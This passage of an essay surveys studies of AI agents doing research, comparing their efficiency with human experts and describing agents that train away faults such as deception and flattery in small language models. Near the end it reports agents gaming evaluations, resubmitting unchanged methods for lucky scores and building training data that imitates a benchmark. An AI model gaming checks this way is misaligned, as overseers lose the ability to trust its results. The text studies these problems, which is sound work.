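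Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At the central estimate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

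The models were less impressive in other ways. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts always had the scoring method.

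An AI model also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a major component new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published techniques, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% modified a technique. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence on whether people or models are better at inventing something new.

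TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. *rTaste* (2026) tests part of this by giving AI agents a published paper and letting them choose what to investigate next.

A second experiment concerns alignment itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed ways to train the fault away, tried them and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the trained models on several benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged their general abilities.

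The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the least progress on flattery and the most on exploiting a flawed measure of success. They also reduced all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven faults the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours.

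This comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts on each fault, which favours lucky scores. In a fairer comparison for a funder, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches in which agents started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which agents chose their own, and found similar results. On problems that people have already defined and can measure, an experienced researcher's suggestion seems to add little.

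Work of this kind is also cheap. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that in a previous experiment, nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on a different alignment problem. They closed 97% of the gap between a weakly supervised model and one trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues titled their earlier draft *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the result fairly because an agent cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed. They also warn in the draft that some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes of training.

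Other work suggests that people will have trouble checking what the agents produce. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* uses three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact to argue that researchers need better tools for inspecting such work and deciding whether it is useful.

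The abilities most worth forecasting are therefore choosing important problems, noticing dangers that no benchmark covers, and recognising when a good score is misleading. Most early markers don't measure these abilities. SMPY's tests, the olympiads and coding tests all set the problem for the candidate, and somebody already knows how to score the answer. AI agents now do best under the same conditions. Olympiad winners may also be unusually good at choosing problems, but nobody has tested this. MATS's test of research taste comes closer to measuring these abilities, and its scores were unrelated to the rest of the application. The TASTE study found that even experienced researchers often disagree about which alignment proposals are promising.

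In a work trial, a funder could give candidates a team of AI agents and several weeks, and ask them to choose a problem instead of assigning one. Judging their choices would still depend on taste, but part of the trial could have known answers. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data that imitated a benchmark. A funder could mix such cases with honest ones and see which candidates find the cheating.
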